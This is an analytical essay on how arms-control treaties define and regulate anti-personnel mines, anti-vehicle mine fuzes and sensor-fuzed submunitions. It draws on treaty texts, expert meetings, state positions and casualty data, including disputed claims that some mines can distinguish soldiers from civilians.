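Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996, restricts the use of anti-personnel mines. It defines them as mines that disable, wound or kill and are "primarily designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It bans those that ordinary detection equipment cannot find. Long-lasting mines must lie inside a marked area that soldiers fence and monitor, and mines scattered from a distance must destroy or deactivate themselves after a set period. Armies must also record where their mines are. In effect, these rules turn the defenders' reply into law. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have all accepted the Protocol.

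The 1997 Ottawa Convention, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, covers any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will incapacitate, injure or kill one or more people. Its parties undertake never under any circumstances to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer such mines. The ban applies without proof that a given mine is indiscriminate. Parties have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land, and they may not attach reservations to the treaty.

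The drafters at Ottawa left out the word "primarily" because it could have let a government claim that a mine set off by people was primarily meant for something else. Germany and other states had declared that the word served only to exclude anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that explode when someone tampers with them, and the convention deals with those mines in a separate sentence. The ICRC notes that states still disagree about whether "designed" refers to what the designer intended or to how the mine actually works. The ICRC itself looks at how the mine normally functions, so an improvised mine counts just as a factory-made one does.

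Both definitions require the victim to set the mine off, so the same munition can be banned in one mode but not in another. The Claymore, for example, stands above ground and throws fragments in one direction. The Ottawa Convention bans it as an anti-personnel mine when it is connected to a tripwire, but not when a soldier fires it by hand, even though the charge, fragments and injuries are the same.

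It makes sense to treat the two modes differently because a soldier watching a path can see that the people on it are farmers, or that they have raised their hands, and can decide not to fire. A soldier who fires at the farmers anyway commits a grave violation, but the ordinary rules on attacks cover that, as they would if the soldier had used a rifle.

| Munition | Amended Protocol II | Ottawa Convention |
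|---|---|---|
| Buried pressure mine that stays live indefinitely | Allowed inside a marked, fenced and monitored area | Banned |
| Scattered mine that destroys or deactivates itself | Allowed if it meets technical standards and the user records its location | Banned |
| Claymore with a tripwire | Allowed for up to 72 hours beside the unit that placed it, or for longer under the rules for other anti-personnel mines | Banned |
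| Claymore that a soldier fires by hand | Allowed, under the rules for "other devices" | Not covered |

### A mine that recognises soldiers perfectly

The Ottawa Convention would ban even a mine that exploded whenever a soldier approached and never when a civilian did. The Convention defines an anti-personnel mine by whether a person's presence sets it off, and a soldier is a person. The definition does not depend on how often the mine mistakes civilians for soldiers, so a more accurate trigger would not exempt the mine.

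Under the general rule on weapons, by contrast, such a mine would be hard to call indiscriminate by nature. Recognising soldiers is still a lower standard than recognising lawful targets, because army medics and soldiers who have just surrendered are protected. A mine that also handled those cases without error would distinguish lawful targets from protected people better than most artillery crews can.

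The convention's preamble cites the principle of distinction, so a government could object that banning a mine that distinguishes perfectly between soldiers and civilians would drive armies towards weapons that kill more civilians. But the preamble also cites the rule against unnecessary suffering, and campaigners objected to what mines do to soldiers' bodies as well as to civilians'. The more persuasive answer is that an inspector can establish who sets off a mine by examining it, but would need access to the software and trials with large numbers of people to establish its error rate. Even then, the result would depend on where an army laid the mine.

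A very good trigger could also fall well short of the one in the thought experiment. Suppose a mine always fires on soldiers and spares 99 of every 100 civilians. In a district where a hundred civilians walk past for every soldier, it would strike as many civilians as soldiers. A treaty that exempted accurate mines would have to specify how accurate they must be and where they may be used, and then rely on the owner's assurance that both conditions were met.

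### What the POM-3 can detect

One such assurance concerns the POM-3, a rocket-scattered anti-personnel mine that Russia unveiled in 2015. That November, DefenseMirror's *Russia Develops Landmine With 'Electronic Brain'* (2015) summarised Russian media reports about the mine, including a claim that it distinguishes soldiers from civilians and explodes only when someone armed approaches. The article names the officials who described the mine's microchip and self-destruct timer, but gives no source for the claim about civilians.

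F. and Jenzen-Jones, in *Russian POM-3 anti-personnel landmines documented in Ukraine (2022)*, examined photographs of POM-3 mines taken in the Kharkiv region in March 2022. They describe a seismic sensor that compares ground vibrations with stored signatures. The mine fires if the vibrations resemble human footsteps and are growing stronger, which suggests someone is approaching. The Ukrainian General Staff gave the same account, according to Hromadske Radio's *russians use anti-personnel mines equip with seismic sensors* (2022).

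*New Russian land mine poses special risk in Ukraine* (2022), a New York Times report, credits this kind of sensor with telling people from animals. But a footstep doesn't show whether the walker is a combatant, and F. and Jenzen-Jones judge the claim that the mine can distinguish civilians implausible given what is public about its sensors. They allow that the mine may also have a magnetic sensor, or that its makers may have planned one. Such a sensor might help to detect a rifle, but farmers carry steel tools too. The AI researcher Toby Walsh also dismissed the claim, as Griffith reported in *AI expert dismisses Russian weapons’ claim as bogus* (2022).

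A second version of the claim is that the POM-3 uses artificial intelligence to recognise friendly soldiers. F. and Jenzen-Jones found no independent source to confirm this either. Yuri Stavitsky, the head of Russia's engineer troops, has similarly spoken of "intelligent minefields" with a friend-or-foe system, in dfnc.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Prosepcts in Engineering Troops*. Even if such a system worked, it would not distinguish civilians from combatants, as the law requires, because it would only separate Russia's own troops from everyone else.

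The better trigger has made the mine more dangerous to some civilians. An ordinary pressure mine goes off when someone steps on it, while the POM-3 can detect an approaching deminer. James Cowan, who leads the mine-clearance charity HALO Trust, told the New York Times that his organisation had no response to this threat. The fragments can kill or injure people up to 16 metres away, according to Human Rights Watch (2022), so a civilian walking beside a correctly identified soldier would also be in danger.

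Ukraine may be attempting something closer to the thought experiment. OECD's *Ukraine Develops AI-Powered Autonomous Landmines Capable of Target Discrimination* (2026) reports that the country's digital ministry is developing mines that would classify people as civilians, children or combatants and explode or not depending on the result. The entry is an AI-generated summary in an incident database, so it is weak evidence that the project even exists, and it gives no test results. If the mines do exist, they raise the wider problems of learned recognition of people. They would also clearly meet the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine, which matters because Ukraine is a party.

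### The withdrawals and the new American policy

Five countries near Russia have left the convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, Finland in early 2026, and Poland on 20 February 2026. Global Rift counts 162 remaining parties. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce new mines.

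All five countries cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia never joined the convention, and governments that expect to fight Russia do not want to give up a weapon it uses freely. This reasoning does not depend on mines having become better at distinguishing combatants from civilians. The five remain bound by Amended Protocol II, so in each country the same mine, with the same trigger, moved from the table's prohibited column to its restricted column.

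Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the convention's operation. Its foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of anti-personnel mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", according to Global Rift. The other parties rejected this at their meeting in December 2025, saying that the convention does not allow suspension, and Landmine Monitor (2025) calls the move unlawful. They have the better legal argument, because a ban that applies "under any circumstances" would mean little if a party could set it aside once a war had begun.

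The United States never joined the Ottawa Convention, but under President Biden it had largely limited its use of anti-personnel mines to the defence of South Korea. President Trump rescinded that policy, and the US Department of War's *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines* (2025), a memorandum of 2 December 2025, replaced it with interim rules. These set no geographic limits and allow the regional military commanders to approve the use of mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". The memorandum ordered a new policy within 90 days, but none appears to have been published by early December 2026, and the interim rules apply until the Secretary signs one.

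The department's reasons are military. Mines let fewer soldiers slow attackers and channel them into areas where other weapons can reach them. To limit civilian harm, the department relies mainly on time limits. Every mine must be built to destroy itself within 30 days and to deactivate if that fails. The department also promises records, feasible precautions and, where circumstances permit, warnings. The time limits answer part of the humanitarian objection, because a mine that has destroyed itself cannot kill a child ten years later. They do not answer the objection that a civilian's footstep can set off a live mine just as a soldier's can.

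The interim rules also let the armed services buy systems that soldiers can activate remotely when a threat appears and switch off when it has passed. Such a system is outside the Ottawa ban if the soldier's signal fires a particular charge at people the soldier has identified, because the charge is then command-detonated. If the signal only arms mines that footsteps then set off, they are still anti-personnel mines under the Ottawa definition, although the soldier has more control over when they are live.

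The United States may already have used scatterable mines again. In March 2026, experts identified American anti-tank mines in photographs from a residential area near Shiraz, Iran (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The mines come from the Gator system, which can also scatter anti-personnel mines. In its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked whether American forces had used Gator, and where. The identified mines were anti-tank mines, so the photographs do not establish that anyone used anti-personnel mines.

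Humanitarian organisations reply that the ban has worked and that the departures endanger it. Parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Landmine Monitor. Amnesty International USA argues that the American reversal will put more civilians at risk and weaken the prohibition for everyone. In June 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, urged states to recommit to ending the production, use and transfer of mines, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026). Some delegations at the December 2025 meeting also argued that the military value of mines does not justify the harm they cause.

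When the Baltic states and Poland recommended withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention, they said they would keep respecting humanitarian law and protecting civilians. Their borders with Russia and Belarus are among the easiest places to keep that promise, because a government can map, fence and guard a border strip in peacetime. It would be much harder to keep in a war of movement, when units scatter mines from a distance and abandon ground they have fenced.

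## Anti-vehicle mines: setting the threshold so that people do not set them off

The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines but allows its parties to lay anti-vehicle mines, because their triggers are supposed to respond to a vehicle and not to a person on foot. Anti-vehicle mines contain far more explosive than anti-personnel mines, so they are deadlier to anyone who sets them off. From the late 1990s until 2006, governments argued about how to keep people from triggering them, including the minimum weight in kilograms that should set one off.

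### Why vehicle mines stayed lawful

When states negotiated Amended Protocol II in 1995 and 1996, many wanted stricter limits on anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC's *Anti-vehicle mines* (2002) explains that the negotiators gave priority to anti-personnel mines and ran out of time to agree on the rest. The Protocol's general rules on placement, precautions and clearance apply to anti-vehicle mines, but it sets few technical standards for them. Only anti-vehicle mines scattered from a distance need a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them, and the Protocol requires this only "to the extent feasible" and sets no time limit.

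Many anti-vehicle mines have an anti-handling device, a second trigger that fires if someone tries to move or clear the mine. Because a person sets off this trigger, the Ottawa Convention's ban on mines that people set off might otherwise have covered most of the world's anti-vehicle mines. Under Article 2(1), therefore, a mine designed for a vehicle to detonate "as opposed to a person" does not count as an anti-personnel mine just because it has an anti-handling device. Article 2(3) defines such a device as one that activates when someone tries to "tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb the mine".

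The word "intentionally" covers an enemy engineer who lifts the mine but not a farmer who knocks it with a hoe. In the ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006), a collection of state positions, Brazil concludes from this that the convention bans anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices that an unintentional act can set off.

The exception also covers only the anti-handling device, not the main fuze, which senses the target and fires the charge. Some anti-vehicle mines had main fuzes, such as a tripwire across a road, that a person could easily set off by accident. Diplomats called these sensitive fuzes, and states disagreed about whether the convention banned them.

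### The expert meeting of March 2001

The ICRC invited government experts to Geneva on 13 and 14 March 2001 to look for a technical solution. Experts from Canada, the Czech Republic and the United Kingdom submitted written statements, and an American expert spoke about US proposals in the CCW. Patrick Blagden and Adrian Wilkinson of the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) briefed the participants on how the mines work. For each type of fuze, the participants considered whether a person could set it off and whether a better design could prevent this while still stopping vehicles. The ICRC's *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001) summarises the discussion.

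Some anti-vehicle mines with pressure fuzes fired under a load of 10 kg, so a toddler could set them off. To find a better threshold, the experts considered the lightest military vehicle, a motorcycle carrying a dispatch rider. They estimated the weight of the soldier and equipment at 75 kg and the motorcycle at 100 to 150 kg, for a total of 175 to 225 kg. Some experts strongly recommended that no anti-vehicle mine should fire below 150 kg. That is a little less than the lightest motorcycle and rider, and twice the weight of the equipped soldier on foot.

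One objection was that armies would respond to a fixed minimum by building vehicles that press more lightly on the ground, which would make the mines useless. Such vehicles are possible, since the Rhodesian "Pookie" had a ground pressure equivalent to only 2.5 kg. Other participants replied that no army was likely to rebuild its whole transport fleet to get under the threshold.

The experts also recommended that, where possible, a mine should fire only if the load covers a wide area. A vehicle's track or wheel presses on a wider area than a foot does, so the mine can respond to how the load is spread as well as to its weight.

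Other fuzes were harder to fix. The experts saw no way to build a tripwire that vehicles would set off but people would not, and they saw no particular military purpose for tripwires on anti-vehicle mines. Several wanted states to treat mines that rely on a tripwire as anti-personnel mines. Breakwires, which fire the mine when snapped or crushed, have the same defect, and the experts advised against using them alone.

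Tilt rods caused more difficulty because they are useful. A tilt rod stands upright above the mine and fires it when a vehicle pushes it over, so the mine works under the whole width of a tank, not just under its tracks. But a person can push the rod over too. Several experts suggested replacing tilt rods with combinations of sensors.

The experts were less worried about magnetic fuzes, because nobody would want an expensive anti-tank mine to explode under a pedestrian carrying a little metal. They knew of no mine that relied only on sound or ground vibration, and recommended that such sensors never respond to voices or footsteps. They welcomed fuzes that combine two or three sensors.

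The experts made little progress on anti-handling devices. A device has to be sensitive to stop enemy engineers from clearing the mine, and several experts doubted that it could distinguish tampering from an accidental knock. Unlike a pressure fuze, it has to respond to people, and an enemy engineer and a farmer differ mostly in intention, which a sensor cannot measure. Many of the experts settled instead for shortening the time for which the mine stays live.

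### Germany's risk table

The discussion then moved to the CCW, where delegates used the term "mines other than anti-personnel mines". Germany's *Sensitive Fuses for Anti-Vehicle Mines* (November 2003) combined data from 19 states with information from the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the GICHD. It sorted eleven types of fuze into four categories.

| Category | Fuzes | Germany's assessment |
|---|---|---|
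| First | Tripwires, breakwires, tilt rods | Not recommended |
| Second | Infrared, seismic and acoustic sensors | Better in combination with other sensors |
| Third | Pressure sensors, fibre-optic wires | Acceptable alone if the load needed suits the intended target |
| Fourth | Magnetic sensors, scratch wires, roller arms | "Reasonably risk-free" |

Scratch wires respond to scraping along the underside of a vehicle, and roller arms respond when a roller turns repeatedly as a vehicle passes over. For pressure sensors, Germany suggested a minimum of 1,500 to 1,800 newtons, the weight of about 150 to 180 kg. The table's assessment of fibre-optic wires is more lenient than that of the 2001 experts, who grouped them with other breakwires as too easy for a person to set off.

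Germany's ranking is mainly about the risk to people on foot, so a magnetic mine ranks among the safest even if it destroys every bus that passes over it. Magnetic sensors, in the last category, count as reasonably risk-free, yet their entry also warns of a "continuous high level of risk to civilian vehicles".

### "Designed to" and "capable of"

Few governments took a public position on whether the Ottawa Convention already banned anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuzes. Human Rights Watch's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Antihandling Devices* (2005) reports that 27 of the 144 parties had stated a view or described their practice. The ICRC's 2006 collection lists 22 states that considered such mines covered and six that disagreed or did not want to discuss the matter under the convention.

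Canada, one of the 22, told the 2001 meeting that pressure fuzes on anti-vehicle mines should not fire below 150 kg, and that it regarded mines with tilt rods as anti-personnel mines. Zambia's 2003 act treats any mine that can go off under less than 150 kg as an anti-personnel mine, along with any that a tripwire or breakwire can detonate.

France argued on the other side that the convention covers mines designed to explode near a person, and that a weapon's design, not its effects, defines it. The Czech Republic said a person could set off any anti-vehicle mine by contact, and did not think even a tripwire breached the convention. The United Kingdom accepted that the convention bans a mine designed even partly to be detonated by a person. But it would not read "designed to" as "capable of", because contact with a person can set off almost any munition in rare circumstances.

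The British objection is a good one against the broadest version of the ban. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) reports that Landmine Action, a British campaign group, and Loughborough University found that a person running, skipping or jumping down from a truck can exert far more force than a weight of 150 kg. A ban on every mine "capable of" being set off by a person would therefore include mines that meet Canada's own standard.

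The objection is weaker against the ICRC's position that the convention bans mines a person can "easily" detonate. This test would clearly ban a mine with a tripwire and probably allow one with a 150 kg pressure plate. The ICRC added that the opposite reading would absurdly ban maiming someone with a small mine but permit it with a much larger one. New Zealand pointed out that a government could escape the ban by saying it had designed a very sensitive mine for vehicles.

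Two parties could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same trigger. Italy decided that the MIFF, an air-dropped anti-vehicle mine with a magnetic fuze, was an anti-personnel mine and destroyed its stock. Germany kept its MIFF mines. It later changed its general position, writing in November 2005 that the convention prohibits any anti-vehicle mine that a person can set off accidentally.

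States agreed more in practice than in their reading of the treaty. The United Kingdom rejected Canada's reading but called tripwires, breakwires and tilt rods unacceptable on anti-tank mines, and had destroyed 21,200 tilt-rod fuzes by 1996. In 2001 Sweden ordered its forces to remove the tripwires from one type of mine before taking it out of storage. In 2004 Slovakia was destroying 8,954 tilt-rod mines. Pressure fuzes changed less. In 2002 Human Rights Watch listed 27 treaty parties that reportedly stocked them, and none had reported any steps to ensure that a person could not set them off.

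To build on this practical agreement, the ICRC proposed in February 2003 that the parties adopt common best practices without giving up their legal positions, and offered to host another expert meeting. By May it had dropped the idea. The ICRC's *Approaches, including best practices, to reduce the humanitarian impact of mines* (2003) reports that states were unwilling to settle the issue this way within the convention.

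### What a heavier trigger can and cannot do

Raising an anti-vehicle mine's threshold from 10 kg to 150 kg takes away almost none of its military usefulness, because every vehicle an army wants to stop weighs more than that. A stricter setting usually makes a weapon miss more real targets, as with the search munitions discussed earlier. Here, the threshold lies between the weights of most people on foot and those of the target vehicles, so it can protect most walkers while the mine still detonates under the vehicles.

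A high threshold does not fully protect people, because a running person exerts extra force and the threshold itself can change. The 2001 experts noted that the load needed to set off a mine in the field can differ greatly from the manufacturer's figure. The threshold can also fall with age, so a margin that was safe at manufacture may be gone twenty years later, when the mine is still in the ground. Human Rights Watch cites German research on one mine whose old, corroded detonators made it fire below its standard 180 kg, which led the German army to replace them.

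There is no similar gap between military and civilian vehicles, so if the threshold were too high for a bus to set off the mine, an army lorry would not set it off either. A tank might even fail to set off a mine that a bus would, because tank tracks spread the weight over a large area, while the wheel of a bus concentrates it on a small one.

Other sensors have the same limitation. The 2001 experts thought a magnetic fuze would "almost certainly" respond to a civilian car or a tractor, and Germany acknowledged that infrared sensors still posed some risk to civilian vehicles. Combined sensors can recognise a narrower class, such as heavy tracked vehicles, but an army that also wants to stop supply lorries cannot use so narrow a class. Article 36's *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012) calls weight "a very poor proxy for military status". Weight does distinguish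 vehicles from people fairly well, but that is an easier task, and the argument about 150 kg dealt only with that.

### Who sets off vehicle mines

*Global mapping and analysis of anti-vehicle mine incidents in 2018* (Hofmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed count of casualties. The data come from the GICHD and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which began collecting them in 2015 and recorded 727 incidents through 2018. These incidents killed or injured 2,077 people. Civilians made up 55% of the casualties whose status was known.

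In 2018, anti-vehicle mines killed 226 people and injured 343 in 199 incidents across 23 states and territories. Of the 429 casualties whose status was known, 229 were civilians. The type of vehicle was known in 118 cases, and 60 of these vehicles were civilian or humanitarian, including nine agricultural vehicles. On these figures, a vehicle that set off a mine was about as likely to be civilian as military. In Cambodia, tractors set off the mine in four of the six incidents.

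About 70% of the 2018 incidents were identified from reports by mine-clearance programmes and other organisations, and the rest from the press in eight languages. The researchers left out remotely detonated charges. They often had to infer the type of mine, because little remains after an explosion, and they classed 62 of the 199 incidents as only suspected anti-vehicle mines. For another 85, they could not establish whether the mine was factory-made or improvised. They acknowledge that some casualties may have gone unreported.

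The civilian share is well below the 84% to 90% that Landmine Monitor reports for all mines and explosive remnants. This is only weak evidence that triggers set for heavier loads protect people on foot, because the researchers searched the press for incidents such as explosions under vehicles on roads outside cities, and would probably have missed a pedestrian who set off an anti-vehicle mine. The share also depends on who uses the mined roads. In Mali, 85% of the civilian casualties in 2018 were in the more densely populated centre of the country, while all 47 peacekeeper casualties were in the north.

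Earlier figures were much rougher. In 2002 the ICRC said that no global statistics existed. A search of news databases and its own records from June 1999 to August 2000 found 12 incidents that killed about 100 civilians and injured 140. That is about 20 casualties per incident, against fewer than three in the later count, probably because news agencies mainly report the worst cases. In one of the 12 incidents, a bus hit a mine near Vila-Nova in Angola in December 1999, killing seven people and seriously injuring 16.

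A mine can also do harm without exploding. In Mozambique, people avoided part of the road between Milange and Morrumbala for ten years because they suspected it was mined, and floods on the alternative route repeatedly cut off two towns. When the HALO Trust cleared the road in 1995, it found one anti-vehicle mine. Changing that mine's threshold would not have reopened the road, and the mine would not appear in a count of false attacks.

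### How the CCW talks ended

States in the CCW negotiated for about five years over a new protocol on anti-vehicle mines. According to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report on the Work in 2006 on Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2006), the hardest questions were whether every mine should contain enough metal for a detector to find, and how long a mine should stay live. Fuzes were a lesser obstacle. Some delegations said binding rules on metal content and active life would weaken their national defence for a marginal humanitarian benefit.

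The rules on fuzes had become weak by then anyway, and a government could have accepted the whole draft of October 2006 and still laid mines with tilt rods. The draft said that states "should, to the extent feasible" follow a list of best practices in a voluntary annex. An alternative version dropped the list and applied only to future production. The draft also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" for a person to set off, restoring the word "primarily", which the Ottawa drafters had removed.

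The CCW's Third Review Conference met in Geneva from 7 to 17 November 2006. Its *Final Document* (2006) records that the parties always decide by consensus, so a few objectors could block a protocol. According to Fihn and Harrison's *WILPF report from the 2006 Review Conference* (2006), Germany called for a legally binding instrument, but the United States and Russia saw no point in continuing work without consensus. Pakistan said the mines were legitimate defensive weapons and that no credible statistics showed harm to civilians. The conference agreed only to set aside two days for the subject in 2007.

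Pakistan's point about the statistics had some merit, since the systematic count did not begin until 2015. Over the first four years of the count, Pakistan had 296 casualties, the third-highest number.

Eleven states, including Australia, Canada and the United States, then stated in the CCW Third Review Conference's *Declaración sobre las minas antivehículo* (2006) that they intended to adopt the following practices as national policy. Outside areas where guards, fences or other means keep civilians out, they would use only mines that ordinary equipment can detect. These mines would also have to destroy or neutralise themselves, with no more than 10% failing to do so within 45 days, and a backup mechanism would ensure that no more than one in a thousand still worked after 120 days. The states would transfer mines only to governments with the same policy, and only mines that met these standards,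 except for destruction or work on mine clearance.

By February 2007, 25 states, including France, Israel and the United Kingdom, supported the CCW Third Review Conference's *Declaration on Anti-Vehicle Mines* (2007). Germany announced a separate policy that all its anti-vehicle mines would be detectable and have a limited life. These are political commitments, not treaty obligations, and the joint declaration has no clause on fuzes. According to the report of a later meeting, published by GICHD (2016), there had still been no specific international action on these mines.

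In 2012, Article 36 objected to the assumption behind the talks. It argued that a victim-activated weapon can avoid striking civilians and combatants alike only if its trigger does not respond to civilians or civilians stay away from it. The CCW had done little about triggers, and its proposals allowed some mines in places still open to civilians, as long as the expected harm was not excessive. Article 36 feared that the same reasoning would permit armed machines that move around striking military and civilian vehicles at random.

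That comparison overstates what the law allows, because Amended Protocol II still requires soldiers to direct each mine at a military objective. But the criticism of the proposals is fair. A detectable mine laid on an open road could meet the declaration's standards if it destroys itself after 45 days, but until then either a bus or an army lorry could set it off.

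## Sensor-fuzed submunitions and the treaty test of a "single target object"

Sensor-fuzed submunitions scan the ground as they fall and fire only when they detect something that matches a target profile, so they come closer than mines do to recognising a target. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions, but a clause negotiated with sensor-fuzed weapons in mind leaves a few types of them outside the ban. This exclusion does not establish that their sensors can tell lawful targets from everything else.

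### From release to strike

The 155 BONUS, made in Sweden and France, and the German SMArt 155 are artillery shells that each carry two submunitions. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon is a bomb that carries 40, which its maker, Textron, calls skeets. The version with a kit that corrects for wind is the CBU-105.

*Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) describes how these weapons work. The shell or bomb opens above the target area and releases its submunitions. SMArt submunitions descend on parachutes, while BONUS submunitions have small wings and fall faster. Both spin at an angle as they fall, so their sensors sweep the ground in a spiral that tightens towards the centre. A SMArt submunition searches about 35,000 square metres and a BONUS submunition about 32,000, each roughly the area of a circle 200 metres across. BONUS covers its area in less than four seconds.

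During the sweep, the submunition checks objects for heat and shape. The second version of BONUS measures heat with an infrared sensor and shape with a laser. It rejects an object that is too high, too low or too wide, or whose heat reading falls outside the stored profile. SMArt combines infrared with radar. If an object matches, the submunition fires a metal slug down at it, because armour is usually thinnest on top. If nothing matches, the submunition destroys itself at a set height. If that fails, its battery runs down, which makes a later explosion much less likely.

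According to GICHD's *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), the decision to fire depends on detection confidence, and the fuze stays armed if that confidence is high enough. This threshold is movable, as in the search munitions discussed earlier. One reason to keep it strict is that the shells are expensive, at $25,000 to $60,000 each by American estimates from 2002. It does not appear to be public whether any manufacturer uses the "go for broke" tactic of loosening the threshold as the submunition nears the ground.

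According to a GICHD guide, these submunitions have "limited ability to differentiate between military and civilian vehicles". Jenzen-Jones writes that recent models do better, but cites the same guide. The guide's passage on these weapons mentions improvements only in the accuracy of the containers that deliver them. If the target profile fits only tanks, a laser that measures height should help to rule out a tall bus. As with mines, though, the bus loses that protection if the army also wants to destroy supply lorries.

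The small search area probably protects civilians more than the sensors do. A BONUS submunition scans only a few hectares, about 1/1,500 of the 50 square kilometres in the earlier worked example, so the risk to civilians depends mostly on what the gunners know about that area.

### Applying the five conditions

The Convention defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kg. All three weapons fit that description. Article 2(2)(c) excludes any munition that meets all five of its conditions, and a munition that fails one is banned. The table applies the conditions using Jenzen-Jones's data.

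| Condition | SMArt 155 | 155 BONUS | Sensor Fuzed Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Yes: 2 | Yes: 2 | No: 40 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Yes: 6 to 7 kg | Yes: 6.5 kg | No: about 3.4 kg |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
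| Result | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Banned |

Whether the American bomb meets the Convention's definition of a cluster munition depends on what counts as a submunition. The bomb releases ten canisters, each of which releases four skeets. Textron does not regard the skeets as submunitions. If the canisters counted instead, the bomb might fall outside the definition, because each canister weighs 29 kg and the definition covers only submunitions under 20 kg. Jenzen-Jones rejects that reading because the Convention defines an explosive submunition as something that a cluster munition releases and that works by detonating a charge, and a skeet fits that description.

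The last two conditions deal with duds, the submunitions that fail to explode and lie on the ground for years. They require certain mechanisms but do not set a maximum failure rate. Arms-industry representatives had argued that one weapon left so few duds that it should not count as a cluster munition. Norway responded in a 2012 statement, recalling that states had discussed using failure rates in the definition before the Dublin conference and had rejected the idea.

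The self-deactivation condition is also less demanding than Norway's (2008) proposal that such a mechanism should leave the unexploded object "safe to handle". The adopted definition requires only that the munition become inoperable through the irreversible exhaustion of a component, such as a battery. GICHD warns that a dead battery makes an accidental explosion less likely but does not make a submunition safe.

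The conditions on number and weight concern how widely one munition spreads its explosions. Docherty (2009), a Harvard lecturer and Human Rights Watch researcher who took part in the negotiations, explains in *Breaking New Ground* that the weight limit stops manufacturers from shrinking submunitions to fit more into a container. Critics whom Jenzen-Jones cites call both limits largely arbitrary, because neither can be shown to prevent indiscriminate effects. They have a point about the exact figures, but a limit on number does restrict how many mistaken attacks a single munition can make. A SMArt shell can make at most two and the American bomb 40, although an army can always fire more shells.

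Neither limit makes a sensor more accurate. The Convention bans the Russian RBK-500 SPBE-D bomb because it carries 15 sensor-fuzed submunitions, each weighing about 17 kg. Jenzen-Jones concludes that a Russian rocket with five submunitions of the same type would fall outside the ban, provided that they have the required self-deactivating feature, which is unconfirmed. Both weapons would have identical sensors and target profiles. The Convention also sets no requirement for how accurately the carrier arrives. Jenzen-Jones judges the banned CBU-105 to have the most precise delivery of the weapons in the comparison, while the permitted SMArt and BONUS shells are unguided.

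### What a "single target object" is

Only the third condition concerns what a submunition attacks, and it requires a single "object", not a "military objective". A submunition designed to find and destroy a single bus or ambulance would therefore satisfy the condition as well as one designed to find tanks.

The condition also applies only to the submunition's design. It does not specify how often the submunition must select the correct target, on what terrain, or among what other vehicles. A government could meet it without test results by showing that the weapon is designed to detect a single object and fire at it.

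The drafting history suggests that the word "target" does not imply a lawful target. An earlier version spoke of a "point target", a military term for a target at a particular spot, as opposed to an area. Lieutenant Colonel Jim Burke, an Irish officer who led the talks on definitions, reported that this could be made clearer either by defining the term, using a NATO definition with the words "on a single object" added, or by writing equivalent language into the condition itself. Canada's implementing bill later rendered the condition as "a target that is a single object". Each version contrasts a single object with an area containing many. Docherty likewise reads the condition as requiring that the weapon not have a broad area effect.

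Even the requirement of a single target object is less strict than it sounds. Jenzen-Jones accepts that each skeet of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon is designed to engage one object, but notes that the skeet fires several projectiles and may hit other things nearby.

The claim that the Convention endorsed these weapons has a respectable source in Riordan, a New Zealand military judge. In *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, an introductory note for the United Nations, Riordan writes that weapons that meet the conditions "clearly do not produce the indiscriminate area effects and risks" that the treaty addresses. This fits the opening words of Article 2(2)(c), under which the conditions are meant to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from unexploded submunitions.

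Even if Riordan's statement is correct, it does not establish whether an attack complies with the principle of distinction. An area effect is harm from explosions scattered across the ground. Firing one slug into a bus carrying civilians has no area effect, but it is still an attack on civilians. A state party to the Convention may own SMArt 155, but its gunners must still follow the general rules on verification and precautions when they fire it.

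The opening words could also be used to argue for banning these weapons. *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (Borrie 2012), a doctoral thesis based on nearly 90 interviews, reports that negotiators for the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, made this argument to their own supporters. They said that a weapon might meet all five conditions and still be banned if it turned out to have the effects that the opening words describe. This reading is possible but strained, because the sentence presents the conditions as the way to avoid those effects and does not make avoiding them a sixth condition. Even if accepted, the reading would not protect the bus passengers, because the opening words cover only area effects and duds.

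### The debate in Dublin

States negotiated the Convention in Dublin from 19 to 30 May 2008. On 26 May they debated a draft exclusion written by Don MacKay, a New Zealand ambassador. It set conditions on the number of submunitions, point targets, self-destruction and self-deactivation, but not yet on weight. The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) sets out what each delegation said.

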